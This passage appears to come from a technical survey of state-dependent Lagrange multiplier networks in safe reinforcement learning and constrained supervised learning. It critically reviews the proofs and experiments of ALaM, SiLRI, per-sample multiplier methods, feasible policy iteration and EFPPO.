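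| Gradient steps | Fixed target: A | Fixed target: B | Moving target: A | Moving target: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.16 | +0.11 | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| 5 | +0.25 | +0.05 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| 9 | +0.30 | 0.00 | +1.44 | +0.99 |
| 20 | +0.37 | −0.07 | +3.20 | +2.20 |
| Intended change | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.10 |

Further steps correct the interference between the states if the target is fixed, although B's multiplier still moves the wrong way for the first eight steps. If the target moves, further steps only repeat the original error. Computing the target once and holding it for all five steps would avoid this repetition, but correcting the interference in this example would still take more than five steps.

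The loss covers only sampled states, so even an exact fit to a fixed target would not prevent the network from forgetting the multipliers of other states. Adding stored examples of hazardous states, with their old multipliers as targets, would address this, but ALaM uses only its replay buffer.

### Whether ALaM was the first stable method

Zhang and colleagues say their approach is, to the best of their knowledge, the first to stabilise the training of multiplier networks. They do not cite Bohez and colleagues or Park and Van Hentenryck. The 2019 method of Bohez and colleagues already combined a multiplier network with a rescaled objective, and its network was steadier than a scalar multiplier in the one robot task that compared them. This is thin evidence against the idea that every earlier multiplier network was unstable.

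Park and Van Hentenryck's method has nearly the same dual update as ALaM. Both use the same target, a regression loss and a capped penalty factor. ALaM adds the extension to reinforcement learning, where the data change with the policy and critics must estimate the constraints. A narrower claim that ALaM is the first to use augmented Lagrangian regression for pointwise constraints in reinforcement learning would be easier to defend.

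### The convergence proof

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of ALaM, in which the policy minimises the augmented Lagrangian exactly in each round and the network reproduces its target exactly. The multipliers are functions with a finite integral of their square, and $\|\lambda\|^2$ denotes that integral. The dual function is $g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\{J(\pi)-\int\lambda F\}$, and the aim is to minimise it over nonnegative functions. The argument runs as follows:

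1. The dual function is convex, so its slope never decreases along any line. In technical terms, the slope of $g$, extended to account for the constraint $\lambda\ge0$, is a maximal monotone operator.
2. The policy that minimises the augmented Lagrangian at $\lambda^k$ also minimises the ordinary Lagrangian at the new multiplier $\lambda^{k+1}$. Its constraint values therefore give the slope of $g$ at the new point, not the old one.
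3. The update is therefore a proximal step, which minimises the dual function plus a charge for moving away from the current multiplier:
$$\lambda^{k+1}=\arg\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{g(\lambda)+\frac1{2\rho}\|\lambda-\lambda^k\|^2\Big\}.$$
4. If $\hat\lambda$ is any optimal multiplier, monotonicity gives
$$\|\lambda^{k+1}-\hat\lambda\|^2\le\|\lambda^k-\hat\lambda\|^2-\|\lambda^{k+1}-\lambda^k\|^2.$$
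The distance to the optimum never grows, and the steps shrink to zero.
5. The sequence is therefore bounded, and every weak limit of a subsequence is an optimal multiplier. A standard lemma then shows that the whole sequence converges weakly to one of them.

A second theorem shows that every weak limit of the policies is optimal for the constrained problem.

The method can use large step sizes because of the third step. In the speed problem with $\rho=5$, each proximal step divides the multiplier's error by 6, so the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.417, then 0.486, then 0.498. Plain dual ascent with a step size of 5 and an exact best response alternates between 0 and 2.5 forever.

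Weak convergence of a state-dependent multiplier $\lambda^k$ guarantees only that its average against any fixed weighting of states converges. Its value at a particular state may not converge. For example, the functions $1+\sin(ks)$ converge weakly to 1 as $k$ grows, while their values at most states keep moving between 0 and 2.

The assumptions are also demanding, since the proof requires the return to be concave in the policy and the cost value to be convex in it at every state. The two-junction problem from the second section violates both requirements. Its cost from junction X is $p(1+q)$, which is 0 at $(p,q)=(0,1)$ and 1 at $(1,0)$. Convexity would require a cost of at most 0.5 at the midpoint, but the cost there is 0.75. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the usual way to obtain convexity, using occupation measures, is hard to extend to pointwise constraints.

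The quadratic penalty can help even with the two junctions, where the theorem does not apply. The best policy there is only a saddle point of the ordinary Lagrangian. If the penalty weights each start state by its probability, any $\rho$ above about 0.32 turns that point into a local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian, so the agent can settle at the true optimum, which the plain dual method misses. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that the penalty improves the shape of the problem near the solution.

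The proof also assumes that weak convergence of the policies implies strong convergence of their cost values, which Zhang and colleagues call a standard assumption. This assumption fails even when an agent in state $s$ takes one action $a$ at a cost of $s\,a$. Policies that oscillate ever faster around 0.5 converge weakly to 0.5, but their costs keep oscillating and so do not converge strongly. The method may still converge in such a problem, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

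The fourth step compares each multiplier with an optimal one, which the proof assumes exists. Earlier examples show that this assumption can fail because the correct multiplier is a point mass, no finite multiplier enforces the limit, or some states are infeasible. Zhang and colleagues note that a network's output is bounded on a bounded state space, but this bound can grow from one round to the next.

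The theorem assumes exact approximation, which is the most serious gap between theory and practice. Interference and forgetting are approximation failures, so they would not occur in a network that reproduced every target exactly. The theorem therefore supports the augmented Lagrangian update in general, but it does not imply that a real multiplier network will be stable.

### Experiments with SAC-ALaM

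Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Five simulated robots, from a simple point to the four-legged Ant, had to obey speed limits, reach goals past obstacles, press buttons or circle inside a boundary. Each method was trained five times per task, for 4 million steps each time. The limit on the cost value was 0.1. With a limit of zero, ALaM's target could never fall below the current multiplier.

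Four of the baselines used the same soft actor-critic base:

| Method | Safety mechanism | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | Scalar multiplier | Pronounced oscillation, severe violations in the button tasks |
| SAC-LagNet | FAC's multiplier network | Pronounced oscillation, overcautious in harder tasks |
| SAC-PID | PID control | Less oscillation, often at the expense of return |
| ASAC | Augmented Lagrangian with a direct multiplier update | Less oscillation, often at the expense of return |
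| SAC-ALaM | Augmented Lagrangian with regression | Stable, with the best overall balance of return and cost |

The other baselines were two on-policy methods and feasible policy iteration, which uses no multiplier network. The on-policy methods struggled to meet the limits even in simple tasks, and feasible policy iteration was overcautious in the harder tasks. The common base makes this comparison much cleaner than the one in the original FAC experiments.

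The paper presents its results as curves. For its overall ranking, scores are rescaled within each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, so a small difference in one task can count as much as a large one in another. All the results come from the method's designers, and no independent replication is available.

To isolate the effect of the regression step, Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that kept the augmented Lagrangian but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent. This variant oscillated more than SAC-ALaM and did worse on both return and safety. They conclude that gradient ascent fails to reach the dual target and corrupts the multipliers of neighbouring states.

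That explanation holds only if the target stays fixed during the five steps. If the code recomputes the target, as the printed algorithm does, the difference must come from something else, such as the effective step size or the treatment of states whose target is zero. The experiments did not include regression without the quadratic penalty, so the separate contributions of regression and the penalty are unknown. The long delay between multiplier updates may also have helped, but the paper gives a single list of settings and does not state whether the plain multiplier network used the same delay.

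### Multiplier maps at different speeds

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the multipliers across the arena for several agent speeds. In the goal task, SAC-ALaM's network gave high values in and around the obstacles. At higher speeds, the values were lower inside the obstacles, because a faster agent leaves them sooner, and higher around them, because it needs more room to brake. The plain network lost this pattern at high speed.

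In the circling task, the map was symmetrical for a stationary agent. When the agent moved east, the high values shifted to the right, especially the lower right, where its momentum and anticlockwise path both carry it towards the boundary. The plain network did not show this dependence on speed. SAC-ALaM produced these patterns even at speeds that were rare in training, which is good evidence that its network generalised better.

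The maps do not establish that the multipliers are "well-calibrated", as Zhang and colleagues describe them. An agent inside an obstacle incurs a cost of 1, ten times the limit, so every such state is infeasible and its multiplier keeps growing in proportion to the violation. The cost value is about 18 for an agent that needs 20 steps to leave and about 5 for one that needs 5 steps. The multipliers may therefore be lower at high speed because they grow more slowly, and their values would depend on how long training had lasted.

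A few infeasible states can also dominate the squared error of the multiplier regression. With $\rho=5$, the target for a cost value of 18 is about 90 above the current multiplier, whereas slack of 0.1 lowers a target by at most 0.5. ALaM caps the penalty factor but not the multiplier, so combining it with RCRL's multiplier cap might help.

A proper test of calibration would train SAC-ALaM on a system with a known feasible set, such as the double integrator used to check RCRL's safety critic, and measure how often a large multiplier coincides with an infeasible state. Zhang and colleagues did not include such a test. They compared their maps only with what one would expect from the physics.

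## Multiplier functions for human interventions and data samples

A multiplier function can enforce any requirement that must hold case by case, including those unrelated to physical safety. It can keep a robot's learned policy close to a human helper's actions, or make a supervised model meet a requirement on almost every data point. Researchers have compared the multipliers learned in supervised learning with independently computed ones, but they have not yet done this for SAC-ALaM.

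### Staying close to an imperfect helper

When a robot learns on real hardware, a human operator often watches and takes over if something goes wrong. These interventions speed up learning, but a robot that copies them too closely also copies the operator's mistakes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin et al., 2025) therefore makes the required closeness depend on how consistent the operator is. In one of its tasks, hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook, people picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely where the task needed precision.

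Their method, SiLRI, solves the problem

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)\ \text{ for every } s,$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the robot's action, $\beta(s)$ is the operator's average action in state $s$, $\sigma_\beta(s)$ is the standard deviation of the operator's actions there, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Most states that the robot visits contain no human action to compare with, so a network predicts $\beta(s)$ and $\sigma_\beta(s)$. It learns them by maximising the likelihood of the recorded interventions under a normal distribution.

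The critic $Q$ learns from a reward of 10 for completing the task and −0.05 for every other step. The policy minimises

$$\mathbb E_s\left[\frac{-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2}{1+\lambda(s)}\right],$$

and the multiplier network minimises

$$\mathbb E_s\Big[-\lambda(s)\,\big(\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2-\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s)-c\big)\Big],$$

with $\kappa=6$, the number of action dimensions, and $c=0.1$ as extra tolerance. The policy loss has the same division by $1+\lambda$ that Bohez and colleagues used, so with $\lambda=0.3$ reward has 77% of the weight. To keep the multiplier from growing too fast, its learning rate is a hundredth of the policy's.

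The code uses a looser constraint than the theory. An appendix derives a limit of $\kappa\sigma_\beta^2$ on the squared distance, but the loss uses $\kappa\sigma_\beta+c$. With $\kappa=6$ and an operator standard deviation of 0.05, the derived limit allows a distance of 0.12 and the loss allows 0.63, in an action space where each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1.

The appendix starts from a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The appendix's theorem states that every policy within this bound also meets the distance limit, but the inequality in the proof supports only the converse, that a policy meeting the distance limit stays within the divergence bound. The method needs the converse.

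### A constraint that every state can satisfy

A robot that outputs $\beta(s)$ exactly is at distance zero, so it meets the limit with a margin of at least 0.1 in squared distance. Every state is therefore feasible and satisfies Slater's condition. If there is no duality gap, the correct multiplier in a state is at most ten times the value the robot would lose there by copying the human.

A large multiplier therefore indicates that the critic predicts much more reward for an action outside the tolerance, not that the state is infeasible. This prediction may be wrong, especially early in training. As in SSAC, the constraint depends only on the current action, so FAC's problem of applying the wrong multiplier does not arise.

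Copying the human always satisfies the constraint, but it is not always a good action. If an operator steers left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, the average action leads straight into it. The standard deviation is large here, so the robot is free to choose a side. A consistent mistake is harder to correct. If an operator always approaches a hook from a poor angle, the standard deviation is small and the constraint holds the robot close to that angle.

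### Results on real robots

Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two robot arms that used camera images. The tasks included inserting a USB plug, folding a rag and picking up a spoon. Training began with 20 human demonstrations per task and lasted 40 to 65 minutes. There were three baselines:

- HIL-SERL uses interventions as extra experience but has no imitation term.
- ConRFT combines reward with imitation at a fixed weight of 0.5.
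- HG-Dagger only imitates.

SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the cabinet-opening task, SiLRI took about 15 minutes, and the two reinforcement learning baselines took 10 to 20 minutes longer. HG-Dagger often learned fastest in the first ten minutes but became less reliable as imperfect interventions accumulated.

After training, the team ran 15 trials of four tasks, first normally and then while someone moved the object. The table gives the number of successes in the normal trials, followed by the number in the disturbed trials.

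| Task | HG-Dagger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 14 / 1 | 14 / 5 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 8 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 7 / 4 | 10 / 7 |
| Hang the knot | 8 / 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 8 |
| Pick up a spoon | 13 / 4 | 7 / 4 | 13 / 9 | 13 / 12 |

SiLRI succeeded in 41 of the 60 disturbed trials, compared with 20 for ConRFT, the next best. Some differences on individual tasks are small, such as two extra successes in pushing the block undisturbed. In the disturbed knot task, SiLRI failed mainly because the gripper did not close. A separate imitation network controls the gripper, so the multiplier did not affect its behaviour.

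SiLRI also depended less on the operator's skill. On the block-pushing task, one operator needed 99 steps per episode and a less skilled one needed 125. SiLRI's success rate averaged around 74% across the two operators near the end of training. HG-Dagger's average was 63% after an hour, and the lower end of its confidence band dropped to 40%. Each method had only two training runs, so these figures are rough.

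The evidence for a separate multiplier in each state is much weaker than that for the method as a whole. In an ablation on the bin task, removing the imitation term delayed learning by about 13 minutes, and removing the reward term sharply reduced success. A constant weight of 0.5 gave a fast start, but performance later fell as imperfect interventions accumulated. This supports changing the weight during training, but a single learned scalar could also do that.

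SiLRI's experiments did not include a learned scalar multiplier. The published curves show only the mean multiplier in each batch, which rose above 1 in the cabinet task and then settled near 0.3. A scalar could follow the same path. The tolerance $\sigma_\beta(s)$ also varies by state, so some of SiLRI's benefit may come from the tolerance instead of the multiplier. Testing a scalar multiplier on the average excess over this tolerance would have separated the two effects.

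### Requirements on almost every data point

Supervised learning usually minimises an average loss, so good predictions on common examples can offset bad ones on rare examples. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie et al., 2026) imposes a separate requirement on each data point. The model $f$ minimises the average of one loss, $\ell_0$, subject to a constraint on a second loss, $\ell(f,z)\le0$, for almost every data point $z$. The Lagrangian has the same form as in the pointwise problem, with a multiplier $\lambda(z)$ for each data point instead of each state.

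Like the weighted multipliers in the second section, $\lambda(z)$ measures how strongly the constraint at $z$ affects the optimum, relative to the probability of drawing $z$. If a group makes up 10% of the data but accounts for 30% of the total effect, its average multiplier is three times the overall average. Large multipliers therefore indicate data that strongly affect the optimum but seldom appear in a training set.

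Boero and colleagues give an example in which this makes learning arbitrarily slow. The model is one number $\theta$ with loss $(\theta-1)^2$, and the constraint is $\theta\le x$ for every data point $x$ between 0 and 1. The true solution is $\theta=0$, with a loss of 1, and the multiplier is a point mass at $x=0$. A training set of $N$ points enforces only $\theta\le x_{\min}$, where $x_{\min}$ is its smallest value.

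If $x$ is uniform, the smallest of 1,000 points is typically about 0.001, and the loss there is 0.998. Suppose instead that the probability of a value below $x$ is $e^{1-1/x}$, which makes values near zero extremely rare. The smallest of 1,000 points is then about 0.13, and the loss there is 0.76. With a million points, the loss is still only 0.87. The averages of both losses converge at their usual rates, so the problem comes entirely from the unbounded multiplier.

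One remedy is to cap the multiplier at some $\gamma$. Boero and colleagues prove that the capped dual problem is the dual of a relaxed problem, in which the model may exceed its limits but incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of average excess. For uniform $x$, the relaxed problem minimises $(\theta-1)^2+\gamma\theta^2/2$, so $\theta=2/(\gamma+2)$. A cap of 10 gives $\theta\approx0.17$, which violates the constraint at 17% of data points. A cap of 100 reduces this to 2%. The result quantifies the effect of capping a multiplier. Reinforcement learning methods such as RCRL also cap their multipliers, but without this analysis.

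### The cost of using a network

In a finite training set, each example can have its own multiplier, but a list of these multipliers gives no value for a new example. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro replace the list with a network. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues used a similar idea earlier, in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (2020). They described each constraint by its features and trained a model to map the features to a multiplier, in order to handle problems such as fair ranking, which may have one constraint per search query. Their guarantees depend on how flexible the multiplier model is.

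The 2026 paper gives an explicit bound on the cost of this replacement. Let $D^*$ be the optimal dual value for the true data distribution, and $\hat D$ the value obtained from samples with a multiplier network. With high probability,

$$|D^*-\hat D|\le B\nu+\zeta_0+\Gamma\zeta.$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible size of the constraint loss, $\nu$ is the average gap between the optimal multiplier and the closest function the network can represent, and $\Gamma$ is the largest multiplier the network may output. The sampling errors, $\zeta_0$ for the objective and $\zeta$ for the constraint loss, bound the difference between a sample average and the true average for every model in the class. The table uses $B=1$, $\nu=0.05$, $\Gamma=10$ and $\zeta_0=\zeta=0.01$.

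| Term | Source of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $B\nu$ | The network cannot match the optimal multiplier exactly | 0.05 |
| $\zeta_0$ | The objective is an average over a finite sample | 0.01 |
| $\Gamma\zeta$ | The constraint loss is too, and the multiplier amplifies its error | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.16 |

Most of the total comes from the allowed size of the multiplier, and using a network adds only 0.05. If 100 times as much data cuts both sampling errors to 0.001, the total falls to 0.061, and the network's approximation error becomes the largest part.

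Lowering $\Gamma$ reduces the third term but may increase the first, because the network can no longer represent large multipliers. Suppose the optimal multiplier is 50 on 0.5% of the data and zero elsewhere. A network capped at 10 is off by at least 40 on those points, so $\nu=0.2$ even if it is otherwise perfect. With sampling errors of 0.01, the bound is 0.31 for $\Gamma=10$ and 0.51 for $\Gamma=50$. With errors of 0.001, the bounds are 0.211 and 0.051, so a higher cap is justified when there is enough data to make the sampling errors small.

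A theorem in the same paper converts the dual error into bounds on the model's loss and its average violation. If the model class is convex and the relevant smoothness and curvature constants equal 1, the bound on the average violation is

$$\sqrt{2\,(0.16+0.01)}+0.01\approx0.59.$$

That is a weak guarantee for a loss that cannot exceed 1, and it limits only the average violation, although the original constraint applies to every point. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the error vanishes as the data grow and both networks improve.

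The theorems also assume that the dual problem is solved exactly and that the model is exactly optimal for the resulting multipliers, but training only approximates both. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) used dual ascent to train a classifier under several fairness constraints on averages. After the classifier's accuracy had settled, at least one constraint was still violated in 85% of the iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary point would usually have given an infeasible model.

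### Sensitivity on unseen examples

Another theorem in *Learning Samples Importance* shows that a learned multiplier $\hat\lambda$ keeps its meaning as a price on data outside the training set. Let $P(u)$ be the lowest average loss when the limit at each point $z$ changes from 0 to $u(z)$. Then, with high probability,

$$P(u)\ge P(0)-\mathbb E_z\big[\hat\lambda(z)\,u(z)\big]-\varepsilon$$

for every change $u$. Tightening the limits makes $u$ negative, so the loss rises by at least the multiplier-weighted amount of tightening, minus $\varepsilon$. Loosening them where the multiplier is zero can lower the loss by at most $\varepsilon$.

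If the model class is convex, the error is

$$\varepsilon=B\nu+2\zeta_0+2\Gamma\zeta+B\zeta_\Lambda.$$

The new term $\zeta_\Lambda$ is the sampling error of the multiplier network. A larger network can lower $\nu$ but may raise $\zeta_\Lambda$. Because $\zeta_\Lambda$ also grows with the cap, $\zeta_\Lambda = 0.1$ is reasonable with the earlier numbers, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.37$.

Suppose the learned multiplier is 4 on a tenth of the data, and the limits there tighten by 0.5. The weighted change is $0.1\times4\times0.5=0.2$, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the loss increases. For a single example among thousands, the weighted change is far smaller. The guarantee therefore applies to broad regions of the data, and only experiments can show whether individual multipliers are informative.

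### Experiments with per-sample and learned multipliers

Boero and colleagues tested per-sample multipliers by training a model to predict whether a team of language-model agents would solve a coding task. The tasks came from two collections, MBPP and the much less common HumanEval, and the constraint limited the prediction loss on every example. The method gave larger multipliers to HumanEval examples, even though it had no information about which collection an example came from. With multipliers capped at 1, accuracy on HumanEval rose by 10.0% relative to ordinary training, and accuracy on MBPP fell by 0.7%. The average loss on MBPP rose by 41.1%, but mostly on examples that the model still classified correctly. Boero and colleagues did not compare the method with giving HumanEval more weight.

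*Learning Samples Importance* compares per-sample multipliers with a multiplier network on four problems. Its algorithm computes regression targets for the multipliers from an augmented Lagrangian and holds these targets fixed while the network trains. The SAC-ALaM algorithm, as printed, does not do this.

In the first problem, a model classifies 60,000 handwritten digits. The score of the correct digit must exceed each of the nine others by a margin, which makes 540,000 constraints. The second problem is a variant of the agent-workflow problem with 24,489 training examples. On both problems, the network and the per-sample multipliers gave nearly the same constraint violations, objective and accuracy.

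In the third problem, a language model must forget 400 question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors while changing as little as possible elsewhere. Both methods met the forgetting constraints on almost all pairs. The model trained with the network stayed slightly closer to the original, with a divergence of 0.084, compared with 0.106 for the other method.

The fourth problem is to set the output of generators in a test power grid as demand changes, and the network did worse on it. Its violations averaged 2.70% of the permitted range, compared with 0.49% for per-sample multipliers. For the limits on reactive power, the averages were 5.68% with the network and 0.69% with per-sample multipliers. The network's average generation cost was 3.63% below that of the reference solution, but this is no advantage, because a solution can cost less than a true optimum only by breaking constraints.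 The network's worst violation was smaller, at 15.8% compared with 19.9%. The network had to predict 338 multipliers of different kinds for each demand pattern, which may explain why it did worse.

To test generalisation, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro withheld some examples from the multiplier network and compared its predictions with separately trained per-sample multipliers. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen active constraint (one that affects the solution) has a higher predicted multiplier than a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

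| Problem | Active constraints (%) | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.47 | 0.923 | 0.277 |
| Power grid | 5.13 | 0.877 | 0.324 |
| Agent workflows | 54.08 | 0.935 | 0.211 |
| Forgetting | 80.00 | 0.713 | −0.048 |

The network was good at detecting active constraints in three of the problems but poor at ranking all constraints by importance. The paper attributes the low rank correlations to the many multipliers near zero, whose order is mostly noise. This explanation fits the digits and the power grid but not the workflows, where more than half the constraints are active. If "active" means having a positive reference multiplier, an AUC of 0.935 would produce a rank correlation of about 0.65 even if the order within the active and inactive groups were random. Either the network tends to reverse the order within these groups, or the two measures use different definitions.

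In the most direct test of sensitivity, the team grouped unseen digit images by predicted multiplier, added each group's constraints to the problem and solved it again. The objective rose steadily with the group's mean multiplier, whereas random groups all had about the same effect. A clear zero had low multipliers, and a seven that looked like a one had a high multiplier for the constraint separating those two digits. The workflows showed a similar but weaker trend.

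In the workflow problem, larger multiplier networks ranked the constraints better, but the gains levelled off at roughly ten million parameters. A network of that size may take more compute to train than a list of 24,489 numbers, but unlike the list, it can evaluate new examples.

### Assumptions that fail in reinforcement learning

The bounds for supervised learning assume a fixed data distribution, but a reinforcement learning agent's data distribution changes with its policy. Suppose a multiplier network is off by 5 in a hazardous region and accurate elsewhere. The approximation error $\nu$ is 0.05 if the current policy spends 1% of its time in that region, and rises to 1 if a later policy spends 20% of its time there. The bounds also assume that the constraint loss at each example is known exactly, whereas FAC and SAC-ALaM estimate it with a critic.

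The second assumption is that the losses are convex in the model's predictions. Squared error and cross-entropy satisfy it, even though neither is convex in a network's weights. Elenter and colleagues explain that training a rich enough network is nearly a convex problem, because the network can closely approximate any average of its own possible predictions. In reinforcement learning, the cost from a state depends on products of action probabilities at successive states, so it need not be convex in those probabilities. In the two-junction problem of the second section, the duality gap is 0.042 even when the agent can choose any probabilities at the junctions, so a larger policy network would not reduce it.

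The theorems also require at least one model that meets every constraint with a margin, and part of the error bound is inversely proportional to that margin. No such model exists if any state is infeasible or if nonnegative costs have a limit of zero. The requirement can also fail in supervised learning, for example if two identical images have different labels and the constraint is to classify both correctly.

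SiLRI satisfies more of these assumptions than FAC does, but the supervised guarantees do not cover it either. Its constraint is convex in the robot's action, and copying the human always satisfies it with a margin. However, its data still change as the robot learns, its estimates of the human's actions change with each batch of interventions, and its critic need not be concave in the action.

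## Enforcing pointwise constraints without a multiplier

If a constraint is hard, meaning that it allows no violations, the best policy follows the rule behind RCRL. Inside the largest feasible set, it maximises reward without leaving the set, and outside, it keeps the violation as small as possible. A multiplier network has to learn this rule through many small changes to the multipliers, whereas several other methods estimate the feasible set and apply the rule directly. Their designers argue that multipliers make training slow and unstable under hard constraints.

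### Feasible policy iteration

In *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) criticize multipliers on two grounds. In theory, each step of dual ascent requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. The Lagrangian method also guarantees safety only at convergence, so reward and violations can oscillate before then. Practical algorithms avoid the first problem by updating the policy and multiplier together, but the second remains.

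Feasible policy iteration (FPI) repeats three steps:

1. Compute the value function of the current policy.
2. Compute a feasibility function, such as the constraint decay function, to find the policy's feasible region.
3. Update the policy. Outside the region, choose the action that minimises the feasibility function. Inside it, choose the most rewarding action that keeps the next state in the region.

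For example, suppose a corridor has four cells with a hazard beyond cell 1. The first policy always walks towards the hazard, so its feasible region is empty. Its constraint decay function is $\gamma$ in cell 1, $\gamma^2$ in cell 2 and so on, so the first update makes the agent walk away from the hazard in every cell. The new feasible region is the whole corridor, and later updates can optimise reward anywhere in it.

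For finite, deterministic problems, Yang and colleagues proved that the feasible region never shrinks and the value inside it never falls. After $k$ iterations, the error in the feasibility function is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. Dual ascent has no such guarantee for intermediate policies.

The deep learning version only approximates this scheme. A network $G(s,a)$ predicts the constraint decay value of the next state, and the algorithm treats an action as feasible if $G<0.1$. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, this test accepts an action even if a violation is certain 250 steps later. It would therefore treat the braking car 35 m from its obstacle as feasible, even though the car is certain to crash. The threshold is sound only if an agent that can stay safe for a limited number of steps can stay safe forever.

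Inside the region, the policy minimises

$$-Q(s,a)-\frac1t\log\big(0.1-G(s,a)\big)$$

plus the usual randomness term, and $t$ grows during training. The logarithm is a barrier that becomes infinitely high at the threshold. Its derivative with respect to $G$ is $1/\big(t\,(0.1-G)\big)$, which acts as a price on risk. FPI therefore does use a state-dependent price, but it computes the price from the current slack instead of learning it. Applying the same barrier to the two-state example, with its limit of 0.5, gives:

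| $t$ | Action in state 2 | Price in state 2 | Price in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.481 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.498 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

The implied multipliers converge to the correct values, 0.5 and 0, and the cost in state 2 stays below the limit throughout. Dual ascent from zero approaches the same solution but repeatedly violates the constraint on the way. However, the barrier works only while the action is inside the estimated region. Once the action crosses the threshold, the reward drops out of the objective and the policy minimises only $G$.

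Yang and colleagues tested FPI in twelve environments. In four control tasks, they ran trained policies from a grid of feasible starting states and recorded the share of episodes with a violation:

| Method | Car following (%) | Lane keeping (%) | Pendulum (%) | Quadrotor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPI on soft actor-critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scalar multiplier on soft actor-critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
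| Scalar multiplier on PPO | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |

With the same base algorithm, the scalar multiplier was less safe only in the quadrotor task, though its average return was also lower in car following and pendulum. None of the baselines used a multiplier network. ALaM's later tests included two methods that did, and in those tests FPI was overcautious in the harder tasks.

### A budget in place of a price

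So and Fan replace the multiplier with a budget. Let $\ell(s)\ge0$ be a loss for being away from a goal, with $h(s)$ the constraint function as before. Their epigraph form is

$$\min_z\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\,\max\Big\{\max_t h(s_t),\ \sum_t\ell(s_t)-z\Big\}\le0.$$

A budget $z$ is sufficient if some policy stays safe with a total loss of at most $z$. The smallest sufficient budget is the optimal loss of the constrained problem. For a fixed $z$, the inner problem has no constraint.

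In the one-step speed problem, the loss is $(a-1)^2/2$ and the constraint function is $a-0.5$. Solving the inner problem for four budgets gives:

| Budget $z$ | Best speed | Inner value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | +0.086 | Budget too small |
| 0.1 | 0.517 | +0.017 | Budget too small |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | Correct solution |
| 0.2 | 0.451 | −0.049 | Safe but too slow |

Over several steps, the agent spends its budget as it incurs losses, so the next budget is $z'=z-\ell(s)$. The inner value satisfies

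$$V(s,z)=\min_a\max\{h(s),\,V(s',z')\}.$$

So and Fan's algorithm, EFPPO, uses a modified PPO to train a policy $\pi(s,z)$ for random budgets $z$ up to a chosen maximum. It then finds the smallest sufficient budget at sampled states by bisection and trains another network, $z^*(s)$, to predict this budget from the state. EFPPO thus learns $z^*(s)$ instead of $\lambda(s)$, but only after the policy has finished training, so errors in $z^*$ cannot affect the policy's training.

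So and Fan object to multipliers because of the ratchet and the large gradients it causes. The budget $z$ avoids both because it only shifts one of the two terms. PID control did not help in their experiments because all three of its settings only changed how fast $\lambda$ rose. They also point out that designers can estimate an upper bound on a loss more easily than on a multiplier, which measures loss per unit of violation.

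However, $\lambda$ cannot decrease because the constraint is clipped at zero, not because of the multiplier itself, so RCRL avoids this problem by using a signed safety value. So and Fan also object that infeasible states push $\lambda$ up without limit. This objection is strongest for a scalar $\lambda$, because a single infeasible state then raises the penalty weight in every state. A multiplier network can confine the increase to the infeasible states if it distinguishes them well enough from the others.

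The experiments mainly test the scalar version. The table gives the share of trajectories that stayed safe and the share that reached the goal region and remained there, for a simulated one-legged hopper and an F16 fighter jet with a 17-dimensional state.

| Task and method | Safe (%) | Stabilised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: EFPPO | 83.3 | 84.3 |
| Hopper: scalar multiplier with PID | 72.4 | 8.7 |
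| Hopper: fixed penalty of 1 | 67.6 | 66.1 |
| F16: EFPPO | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| F16: scalar multiplier with PID | 82.7 | 1.2 |
| F16: fixed penalty of 1 | 65.7 | 74.2 |

Some of the starting states in these tasks may have been infeasible. In two simpler tasks, which So and Fan tested only from feasible states, the scalar method was safe and stable every time, and its loss was at most about 2% higher than EFPPO's.

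So and Fan also tested a version of FAC-SIS, which has a multiplier network. It stabilised only 18% of trajectories in one of the simple tasks and none in the other, and it was never safe on the hopper. They suspect that its three-parameter safety index was too simple for tasks with complex unsafe regions, which would not be a fault of the multiplier network.

EFPPO has to learn a good policy for every budget, including those it will never use. It also needs a simulator and assumes deterministic dynamics. Errors in the budget network can affect safety too. On the F16, a constant budget of 1.8 kept 85.6% of trajectories safe but stabilised only 2.2% of them, while the learned budget kept 82.3% safe.

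### Learning from recorded actions

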